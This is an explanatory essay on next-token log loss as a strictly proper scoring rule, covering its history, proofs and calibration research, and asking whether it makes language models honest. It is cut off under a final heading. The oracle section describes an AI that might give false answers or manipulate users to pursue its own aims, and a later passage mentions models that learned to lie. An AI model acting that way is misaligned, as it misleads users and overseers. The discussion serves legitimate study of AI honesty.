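# Next-token log loss as a strictly proper scoring rule, and what it implies about the honesty of language models

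## What it means for a forecaster and for a speaker to be honest

A large language model is a program that reads the beginning of a text and computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. It learns to do this from existing writing. At each point in a document, the training procedure compares the program's probabilities with the piece that actually follows, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the program gave to that piece. Statisticians call this penalty the logarithmic scoring rule, and since the 1950s they have known it as a way to grade people such as weather forecasters, because a person who wants a good score does best by reporting the probabilities they really hold. It is still used for this purpose, and LessWrong's reference page *Scoring Rules* describes every score on the forecasting website Metaculus as a version of it.

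Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the logarithmic score is the negative of the loss that developers use to train current language models. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, describe the standard training method as one whose score "encourages honest forecasts". The same formula can therefore be used to keep a meteorologist honest and to train a language model. Whether the trained model is also honest depends on how the training works and on what "honest" means.

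### How a language model learns and speaks

A token is a word or part of a word. "Rain" is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "anemometer" may take several. Suppose a document begins "Tomorrow it will" and the model gives the token "rain" a probability of 0.2. If "rain" comes next, the penalty is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits. If the model had given it 0.4, the penalty would have been about 1.3 bits, and if it had given it zero, the penalty would have been infinite. The average penalty over all tokens is the log loss, also known as cross-entropy, and training gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce this average.

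Developers call this first stage pretraining, and a model with no further training is a base model. A base model only continues text. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer, or more questions if the text looks like an exam paper. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by rewarding whole answers that people or other programs judge to be good. These rewards are not log scores, so the argument from the scoring rule applies primarily to base models.

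Before today's language models existed, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tested how well people could predict text. He had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and supplied the right letter after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, and most of the errors fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. From further experiments, Shannon (1951) estimated in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter when the reader can use the preceding hundred letters, compared with 4.7 bits if all twenty-six letters were equally likely. An ideal predictor with that much context would therefore incur a log loss of about one bit per letter. Shannon's subjects only named their guesses in order, whereas a language model assigns a probability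 to every candidate, and the logarithmic rule scores those probabilities.

### Scoring rules

Rules for grading probabilities grew partly out of a dispute about weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the usual grading systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". It was often easier for a forecaster to work out how a forecast would affect his grade than to predict the weather, so he might forecast something other than what he expected.

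A scoring rule is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the actual outcome and returns a grade. Imagine a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% and must hand in a number. One employer charges her the log loss. Another charges her the probability she placed on whatever did not happen, so that a forecast of 70% costs 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry. Both schemes look fair. Before handing in anything, though, she can work out what each possible report will cost her on average, given what she believes:

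| Reported chance of rain | Expected log loss (bits) | Expected linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.30 |

Under the linear penalty, the forecaster should claim to be certain of rain, although she thinks the chance is only 70%. Under log loss, any forecast other than 70% raises her expected penalty, and claiming certainty exposes her to an infinite penalty that she thinks she has a 30% chance of receiving. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, note that people have often suggested the linear rule, and show that it rewards forecasters for exaggerating the probability of likely outcomes.

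*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) distinguishes proper scoring rules from strictly proper ones. Let S(P, Q) be the score a forecaster expects if she reports the probabilities P but believes the probabilities Q, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that no false report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. A rule that gave every forecast the same score would be proper, but it would give forecasters no reason to be honest. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, is also strictly proper.

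A small change to a proper scoring rule can make it improper. Meteorologists often restate a score as an improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic rule to forecasting. In *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), based on a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, he proposed it as a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately and noted its connection with information theory. According to Bröcker and Smith, he also suggested that the UK Met Office's funding should vary with its score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the later history. McCarthy gave a general description of proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in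 1956, and in the 1970s the rules spread through meteorology, economics and psychology. Savage (1971) used them as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats a probability as one person's degree of belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) supplied the general theory, in which every strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex function and every such function gives a strictly proper rule.

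The logarithmic score is one of many strictly proper scoring rules. Shao and colleagues explain that it suits text because it depends only on the probability given to what actually occurred, which matters when the number of possible texts is enormous. They also found a way to train language models with two other strictly proper rules, Brier's score and the spherical score, and reported substantial gains in the quality of the generated text. Any effect that strict propriety has on honesty is therefore not unique to the logarithmic score.

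### Honest, truthful and calibrated

A forecast is honest when the forecaster reports the probability they believe. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called this match between judgment and forecast "consistency" and distinguished it from "quality", the match between forecasts and the weather that followed. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so has made an honest forecast, even if a better-informed colleague would have said 20%.

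A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her forecasts imply, so that rain falls on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Honest forecasters can be badly calibrated. In a set of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecast was 80% or more, and nothing suggests that the forecasters were lying. A calibrated forecaster may also conceal what she knows. If she gives the historical frequency of rain as her forecast every morning, she will be calibrated over the years, but that forecast is dishonest on a morning when she has just seen a storm front arrive on the radar.

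Speakers usually make assertions without stating a probability. "It will rain tomorrow" is honest if the speaker believes it, and truthful if it rains, regardless of what the speaker believes. A harbourmaster who tells a sailor that the bay is calm because a jammed instrument wrongly shows no wind is honest but not truthful. A hotel keeper who expects sunshine but predicts rain to keep guests in the bar is dishonest, even if it does rain and the prediction turns out to be truthful.

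Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for AI systems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a system honest if it accurately reports its beliefs. Their running example is a program that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. If asked whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded, an honest program would give its best guess, which might be wrong. The developers could not check the guess directly because they have only the same measurements.

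Honest forecasts can still lead to dishonest assertions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain each morning. Instead of publishing that figure, she draws one of ten cards, seven of which read "It will rain" and three "It will stay dry", and reads it out to the public. Over many mornings, the frequencies of her announcements closely match her probabilities, but whenever she draws a dry card, she tells the public something she thinks is probably false. A language model that writes by sampling tokens from its own forecast is in a similar position.

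### The oracle idea

People who worry about the safety of advanced AI took an interest in the link between scoring rules and honesty because it seemed to fit an older proposal of theirs, the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, define an oracle as a design that restricts an AI to answering questions. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), the appeal is that such a system can influence the world only through the person who uses it. The remaining danger is the answers themselves, since a system with aims of its own might give a false answer to steer people toward those aims.

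A proper scoring rule looked like a remedy for deception. If a system can gain only a good score on the current question, and a false report lowers its expected score, then it can only lose by deceiving. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore mention proper scoring rules as a possible training objective for oracles. The idea became more pressing with language models, which were capable question-answering systems whose first stage of training already used such a rule.

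Some researchers still hope that an oracle, an AI confined to answering questions, would be safe. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) uses the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues as its leading example. This proposed system would have no goals, and would form theories to explain data and answer questions from them. The paper also repeats two older objections to oracles. Confining a system to answers offers little protection if its aims already conflict with its users' aims, and publishing a prediction can change the event it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke go further and expect most oracles to have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. A reward for accuracy removes that motive only if the system cannot get more reward by making the world easier to predict or by escaping the test.

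### From a proper score to an honest model

Strict propriety is a property of a formula, and, as Bröcker and Smith stress, one can establish it before looking at any data. It implies nothing about the character of whoever is being scored. Even for a human forecaster, the formula implies an honest report only if we assume that the forecaster cares only about maximising the expected score. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* warns that to recover a person's beliefs with a proper rule, one must first know how that person treats uncertainty.

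Gneiting and Raftery distinguish two uses of proper scores. In elicitation, the score gives a person a reason to state a belief she already has. In estimation, a statistician uses the score to fit a formula with adjustable numbers to data. Pretraining a language model is estimation. It alters the model until the outputs match the patterns in the text, and does not elicit an opinion that the model could have withheld. Shao and colleagues call a forecast honest when the model reports the true probabilities, but in a weather forecaster we would call that accuracy. A model can be honest in the ordinary sense only if it has beliefs that its reports could match or fail to match. Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume in their analysis that models have such beliefs.

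The inference to be tested runs from "scored by a strictly proper rule" to "honest". For a language model that talks to people, it requires all of the following:

1. Log loss is lowest when the model gives each token the probability with which it really follows the preceding text, and actual training comes close to that minimum.
2. Accurate probabilities for tokens yield accurate probabilities for whole answers, however the answers are worded, and post-training does not spoil them.
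3. What is likely to appear next in a document is also likely to be true.
4. The model's predictions do not affect the outcomes they are about, or training never favours a prediction for its effects.
5. The sentence that the model finally produces states something that the model itself believes, as opposed to something that suits a character in the text.

The first half of the first condition can be settled mathematically. The other conditions depend on what the training text contains, how developers train and use the model, and what it means for a model to believe anything.

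## How log loss rewards the true next-token distribution

A language model minimises its expected log loss by giving each token its true probability of following the preceding text. The proof splits the expected loss into a part that depends only on the text and a part that depends on the model's error.

### The loss on a token and on a text

P(x | c) is the probability that the model gives to the token x after the context c, the text so far. When x is the next token, the loss is −log P(x | c). The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and the natural logarithm, which is usual in machine learning, gives nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

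A text is a string of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The chain rule of probability builds the probability of the whole string out of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Suppose a model continues "Tomorrow it will" with "rain", "all" and "day", giving them probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 in turn. The losses are 1.61, 2.30 and 0.11 nats, or 4.02 in total. The probability of the whole phrase is the product of the three, 0.018, and −ln 0.018 is also 4.02. A model that gives the right probability for every token therefore gives the right probability for every text.

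### Entropy and divergence

Suppose that after some context the next token really follows the distribution Q, and the model reports P. Its expected loss is −Σ Q(x) log P(x), summed over all tokens x. Adding and subtracting Σ Q(x) log Q(x) splits this into two terms:

expected loss = −Σ Q(x) log Q(x) + Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)]

The term −Σ Q(x) log Q(x) is the entropy of Q, the loss that remains even when a forecaster reports Q. It is zero when only one token can follow, and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q, the extra loss from reporting P when the true distribution is Q.

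The divergence is never negative because ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive number z, with equality only when z = 1. Setting z = P(x)/Q(x) for each token that can occur, multiplying by Q(x) and summing gives minus the divergence on the left and the sum of P(x) minus the sum of Q(x) on the right. Over these tokens the Q(x) sum to 1 and the P(x) to no more than 1, so the right side is zero or less. The divergence is therefore at least zero, and it is zero only if P equals Q. The model cannot change the entropy, so its expected loss is lowest only when P equals Q, which is what makes log loss strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery show that every proper rule has its own entropy and divergence. For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities.

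Suppose three tokens can follow a context, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares four reported distributions. Its last column shows the linear rule again, this time as a reward equal to the probability given to the actual token.

| Report | Expected log loss (nats) | Divergence (nats) | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.898 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.003 | 0.105 | 0.53 |
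| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.099 | 0.201 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.60 |

The true probabilities have a lower log loss than either the overconfident or the underconfident report. The linear score, where higher is better, is again highest for claiming certainty.

Averaged over the contexts in a body of text, the expected loss is the average entropy plus the average divergence. Researchers use this split to interpret how loss falls as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fits the loss as the sum of a constant, which estimates the entropy of the data, and a shrinking remainder, which approximates the divergence. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimated the constant for recent web text at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. A letter of plain English takes one byte, so this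 is about 0.46 bits per letter, less than half of Shannon's estimate of one bit. The comparison is loose because the texts differ and the models could read much more than a hundred letters of context. More context never increases entropy (*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, 2026), so the "true" distribution of the next token depends on how much of the text the model can see.

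### Locality and the other proper rules

Statisticians call the logarithmic score local because it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the token that occurred. Suppose the most likely token in the example comes next. A forecaster who reported 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and one who reported 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 have the same log loss. The Brier score, written so that higher is better, is 2P(x) minus the sum of all the squared probabilities. It gives the first forecaster 0.74 and the second 0.76, because the second split the remaining probability evenly.

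Bernardo proved in 1979 that, with more than two possible outcomes, every proper local scoring rule is essentially the logarithmic score. He thought that only the probability near the true value should count in judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this view debatable and point out that atmospheric scientists have proposed rules that give credit for near misses. Under log loss, a model that gave "drizzle" a high probability gets no credit for it when the next word is "rain". *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) favours local rules but accepts that locality alone is not enough to decide which rule to use.

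Locality has a practical advantage for language. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens. Computing the log loss on a text requires only the probability of that text, whereas computing the Brier score for a whole text requires the squared probability of every possible text. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring one token at a time, so that each sum ran only over the vocabulary. By the chain rule, a model with the right probabilities at every token also has the right probabilities for whole texts. Locality is therefore convenient for training, but other strictly proper rules can also work.

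Their results with other rules were mixed. When they trained translation and summarisation models from scratch, those using log loss learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets. The spherical score, which divides the actual token's probability by the Euclidean length of the vector of all token probabilities, came second, and the Brier score came last. One possible reason for log loss's lead is that they took their training settings from earlier work that used it.

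Switching to another rule late in training worked better. On English-to-German translation, BLEU, a 0–100 measure of overlap with a human translation, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and to 28.07 with the spherical score. Using these rules to turn LLaMA-7B, an openly available language model, into an assistant brought larger gains, averaging more than three BLEU points over four translation tasks. On the smaller English-to-German model, the logarithmic score fell significantly during the switch while the translations improved.

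All these scoring rules have the same optimum, so switching rules would not have improved a model that had already reached it. Away from the optimum, the rules can rank forecasts differently. BLEU measures how closely a translation resembles a reference translation, so the higher BLEU scores do not show that the new probabilities were more accurate.

Strict propriety also doesn't determine how much a false report worsens the expected score. Shao and colleagues give an example with a hundred candidates, in which the right forecast gives 0.901 to one of them and 0.001 to each of the others. A forecaster who gives the likeliest candidate a probability of 1 has an infinite expected log loss. Her expected Brier and spherical scores, for which higher is better, fall only from 0.8119 to 0.8020 and from 0.9011 to 0.9010. They found that in practice such small differences were too weak a training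 signal for a model to learn the small probabilities.

In *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, Vovk (2015) gives a theoretical reason to prefer log loss. He calls a prediction algorithm optimal for an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes if its total loss is never more than a fixed amount above that of an ideal strategy with unlimited computing time. Any algorithm that is optimal under log loss is also optimal under a broad class of proper rules that includes the Brier and spherical rules. But an algorithm can be optimal under the Brier or spherical rule without being optimal under log loss.

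Researchers have continued to try other rules. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) presents a training method that works with any strictly proper rule, and *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score to models that generate text using continuous quantities. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts several tokens at once as a single point in a continuous space. Such a model can generate samples but does not provide their probabilities, so log loss is unavailable. They used the energy score instead, a strictly proper rule that rewards samples for being close to what came next and for differing from one another. They also found that a measure based on the Brier score tracked log loss closely in ordinary models, with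 a correlation of −0.966. The two rules usually rank models the same way, despite the conflict in the earlier translation experiment.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof applies to expected loss on new text from the same source as the training text. On the training documents, a model can achieve a lower loss than the true distribution would by memorising them, because most long contexts occur only once and a forecast of 100% for the token that followed gives zero loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position* that a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly in many different ways, so a low training loss does not guarantee a low loss on new text. Large language models achieve both because their training sets are so large.

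Real models also stop short of the optimum. If they reached it, models trained on the same text would give identical forecasts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made in training, and pairs whose training differed more. The models in each comparison disagreed, and larger models disagreed only slightly less. In the public families they studied, fitted curves indicate that making the models ten times larger removed between 24% and 37% of the disagreement. Disagreement understates the remaining error, since models can agree and all be wrong.

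A more basic gap concerns contexts that never occur in the training text. The expected loss weights each context by how often it appears, so the model's predictions in these contexts have no effect on it. Reizinger and colleagues showed this with an artificial language in which every text is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, until it had the lowest possible loss on new texts. When they gave it beginnings that break the rules of the language, such as "abaa", it still made the numbers of a's and b's equal 43.7% of the time. Two other models, trained with extra examples that encouraged or discouraged this behaviour, reached the same minimal loss but balanced the letters at very different rates. The loss could not have produced the difference, so it must have come from something else in the design or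 training of the network.

Few contexts are impossible in real text, but many are extremely rare. If a context turns up once in a billion tokens, a forecast there with a divergence of 5 nats adds only five billionths of a nat to the average loss. Reizinger and colleagues proved a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In their theoretical model of text, an ideal predictor has this ability, but other predictors can come arbitrarily close to it in divergence and still lack the ability on sufficiently long prompts. A near-perfect average therefore does not guarantee good forecasts on unusual prompts that a user might write, or on text that the model itself has written.

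### Reporting a belief and fitting a function

Even if a model reaches the minimum log loss, it is unclear whether "honest" is the right word for it, because pretraining fits a function and does not elicit a belief. Strict propriety means that S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), with equality only when P = Q. For a paid forecaster, Q can be what she already believes, and the inequality implies that she should report it. In pretraining, Q is the distribution of the text, and the inequality implies only that the model's output P should match it.

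Suppose an employer switches the forecaster from log loss to the linear score. She thinks the most likely outcome has a probability of 0.6, but she now reports 1 to maximize her expected score. She still believes 0.6 and would bet accordingly. A model trained from the start on the linear score would also learn to output 1, but its training doesn't require it to represent the 0.6 internally, so it may have no private belief that its output misrepresents.

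One response is that the output is the model's belief about the text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss a reading on which a model's "confidence" is shorthand for the probability that one token follows others. They reject it as an account of what researchers usually mean, because researchers attribute to models confidence about facts such as who directed a film. The reading is a natural description of pretraining, but it makes honesty trivial, because if the output is the belief, the two can never differ, whatever the scoring rule. A model trained on the linear score would be honest but wrong in giving 100% to a token that follows 60% of the time. On this view, strict propriety explains why a model's forecasts are accurate but does not make them honest.

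It is also unclear which of a language model's outputs would count as its belief, because its probabilities depend on a setting called temperature, which the user can change. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the temperature affects how those scores are converted into probabilities. Halving the temperature from its usual training value of 1 turns the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Since nothing inside the model has changed, Keeling and Street argue that an arbitrary temperature would distort any degrees of belief it has. They reasonably suggest that the temperature used in training is the least arbitrary choice. A user who lowers the temperature to get more predictable text is therefore no longer sampling from the forecast that log loss rewarded.

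Experiments on networks' internal activity give another reason not to equate belief with output. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers trained to predict tokens from sources with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a source would keep track of how probable each hidden state is. The researchers found these probabilities encoded in the networks' internal activity, along with information about the whole future of the sequence, beyond the next token. A network can therefore contain a more detailed estimate than its output shows. "Belief state" is a technical term here for a set of probabilities, but the output can at least be consistent or inconsistent with them.

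Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that pretraining does not give a model beliefs. They start from the principle that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false, such as that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. They argue that a base model's internal states are there to help predict text, so a state that does this well is not defective even if it represents the world falsely. On this view, such states are not beliefs, and token probabilities are not strengths of belief. A base model could still carry information about the world, as tracks in the snow carry information about animals.

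This argument is strong against beliefs about the weather but weaker against beliefs about text. A state whose function is to get the next token right succeeds when something is true of the text, so it might still count as a belief about the text. The argument also depends on how developers train the model. Hofweber and colleagues allow that rewarding truthful answers, or deliberately selecting true training text, could give a model real beliefs. For such models, they propose to measure the strength of a belief by asking a yes-or-no question and dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.1, the strength is 0.75. They add that the method fails for a model that has learned to lie. Because the method assumes that the model answers as it believes, it can't test honesty.

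Whether a model's apparent beliefs fit together is another kind of evidence about whether it has something like degrees of belief about the world. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones followed probability theory more closely when adjusting their probabilities to new evidence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probabilities estimated from models' internal activity were rarely exactly coherent, although modest adjustments were generally enough to make them so. These results make it more plausible that models have such degrees of belief, but they don't settle the question, since a good predictor of text by reasonable people would also have to produce fairly coherent answers. Keeling and Street likewise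 judge such states plausible but the evidence inconclusive.

If a base model contains an estimate of whether it will rain, log loss does not require the output to express it, because the loss depends only on the output and the actual next token. Training will make the output follow the internal estimate where that helps predict the text, and depart from it where a different output would predict the text better.

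## From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

No real language model reaches the minimum of its log loss, so strict propriety alone does not show that its forecasts are right. A weaker argument for calibration does not require the model to come close to that minimum. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. If it lowered its confidence on those questions to 60%, its average log loss on them would fall from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. It could do this without learning anything more about the questions. A long training run that minimises log loss should already have made such a simple correction.

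### Local loss optimality

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) turns this argument into a theorem about yes-or-no predictions. Under any strictly proper loss, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if she can't lower her expected loss by applying a rule that changes each forecast based only on its value, such as "replace every 70% with 60%".

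The proof applies strict propriety to one forecast at a time. If it rains on 70% of the days on which a forecaster says 70%, replacing that forecast with any other number raises her expected loss on those days. If it rains on only 60% of them, replacing 70% with 60% lowers it. Błasiok and colleagues call the condition local because the forecaster only has to do better than relabelled versions of her own forecasts. Someone else may forecast far better by using information that she ignores.

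A neural network cannot carry out every conceivable rule, so they also proved a version for gradual adjustments, in which similar forecasts change by similar amounts. The largest reduction in loss that such an adjustment could achieve limits the forecaster's calibration error. For log loss, the error, as they measure it, is at most the square root of half that reduction. If the largest reduction is 0.0002 nats, the error is at most 0.01.

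Some methods that minimise log loss fail this condition. The paper's counterexample is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome is always "no" when a measurement is below −1, always "yes" above 1, and equally likely to be either in between. The right forecasts are therefore three flat steps at 0%, 50% and 100%, which no S-curve of the permitted kind can match. The best-fitting curve is badly calibrated, even though the method could have produced a constant forecast of 50%, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

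Large networks are more flexible. A few extra layers can compute a gradual adjustment of the output, so Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained network to have already learned any such adjustment that would noticeably reduce its loss. They present this as a heuristic and do not prove it for the training methods developers use, but it fits the history of image classifiers. Developers trained one generation of them on small sets of pictures until the networks fit those almost perfectly, and the networks were poorly calibrated on new pictures. For a network to be well calibrated on new data, no such adjustment can noticeably reduce its loss on that data. For large language models, that loss is nearly the same as the training loss.

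### Adding up the ways to say "Paris"

When the answer to a question is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, calibrated token probabilities are also calibrated answer probabilities. Open-ended questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each response has its own probability, and none of these is the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

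*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups a model's possible responses to a question by meaning. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the responses that express it, and the model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most likely meaning. The model is semantically calibrated if that meaning is right on 70% of the questions where its probability is 70%, and likewise at every other level. There are too many possible responses to add up, so the researchers estimate semantic confidence from a sample. If 35 out of 50 sampled responses mean Paris, the semantic confidence is about 70%.

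Their main theorem extends local loss optimality to meanings. The relevant adjustments multiply the probability of every response with the top meaning by a factor that depends only on the semantic confidence, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, a factor of 0.643 brings 70% down to 60%, because 0.7 × 0.643 = 0.45 and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.3) = 0.6. A model is perfectly calibrated for a given grouping of responses exactly when no such adjustment would lower its expected log loss. This is true of any grouping, even a pointless one such as sorting responses by length, so the theorem alone can't explain why a model would be calibrated about meanings in particular. The explanation has to come from which adjustments are easy to learn.

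A language model produces one token at a time and cannot rescale a whole response directly. Nakkiran and colleagues worked out how its next-token probabilities would have to change. For each candidate token, the model needs the token's original probability and the chance that the response will end up with the top meaning if that token comes next. With a factor of 0.643, a token that always leads to Paris has its probability multiplied by 0.643, a token that leads to Paris half the time by about 0.82, and a token that rules Paris out by 1. The model then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. These changes begin with the first word, which may be "The" or "It's", before the response has mentioned any city.

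A model can therefore make the adjustment easily if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be spread over the possible meanings. It doesn't need to identify the right meaning. This prediction is easy for a question about the capital of France, but for a long calculation, the model may be unable to estimate its final answer until it has written out the steps. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that base models should be semantically calibrated on the first kind of question, but not necessarily on the second.

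The researchers fully prove only one part of this argument, the equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality. The argument also requires that self-prediction makes the adjustments easy to learn and that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. The researchers prove weaker versions of these two claims and test the whole argument experimentally.

### Testing the prediction

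Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The questions came from four sets: school word problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and factual questions chosen to be difficult (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after reasoning in writing. For each question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1, as in training. Where responses varied in wording, another language model extracted the answers and judged which ones matched.

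Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Size made no significant difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated. Whether a model answered in a word or a sentence also made little difference, as one would expect if calibration depends on predicting the meaning and not the phrasing. Nobody had trained these models to group answers by meaning, so the result is strong evidence that accurate token forecasts can lead to calibrated answers.

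Base models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, but became underconfident when they reasoned in writing first. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 responses was much smaller than the rate at which it was right. Reasoning helps a model by letting it reach answers it couldn't have produced immediately, which also means it can't predict those answers before it starts.

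To test the condition, the researchers trained adapters for five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that can be added to an existing model and trained with little compute. Each adapter was trained to read a GSM8K question and immediately give the original model's answers with the same frequencies. The training did not use the correct answers. Where the adapter matched the frequencies closely, the original model was also well calibrated. The matches were poor when the original model wrote out its reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences, and calibration was poor in those cases too. This is modest evidence, because the fifteen combinations of model and answering style all came from one model family and one set of problems. Still, it is impressive that one can predict a model's calibration without knowing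 any of the right answers.

Many of the instruction-tuned models, which had been trained to follow requests after pretraining, were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The most informative comparison is between the Mistral-7B base model and two models tuned from it. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example responses under the same log loss as in pretraining. The second had supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preference-tuned model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised models were better calibrated. This suggests that the change of objective caused the miscalibration, rather than conversational training as such, although a single model lineage isn't enough to establish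 this.

### Why rewarding whole answers breaks the guarantee

Suppose a developer gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Given the evidence available to the model, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. If the model answers A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest when p is 1. This is the linear scoring rule again, because the chance that a sampled answer earns the point is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that maximises this reward always answers A, so anyone who infers its confidence from how often it gives each answer will conclude that it is 100% confident in A, when the evidence supports only 60%.

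A reward for correctness does not depend on how confident the model says it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a right answer earns the same reward at 51% stated confidence as at 99%. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that such a reward gives a confident error the same score as a cautious guess, and that calibration can therefore get worse while accuracy improves.

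*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning, or training by reward, improves calibration indirectly by favouring careful reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but it left the models overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar kinds of data. The starting models already put high probabilities on their final decisions, whatever reasoning they had written, so there was little well-calibrated reasoning for a reward to reinforce.

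The theory gives no reason to expect a rewarded model to be calibrated, but such a model still could be. It might keep some of its calibration from pretraining, or its developers might reward calibration separately.

### Measurements after post-training

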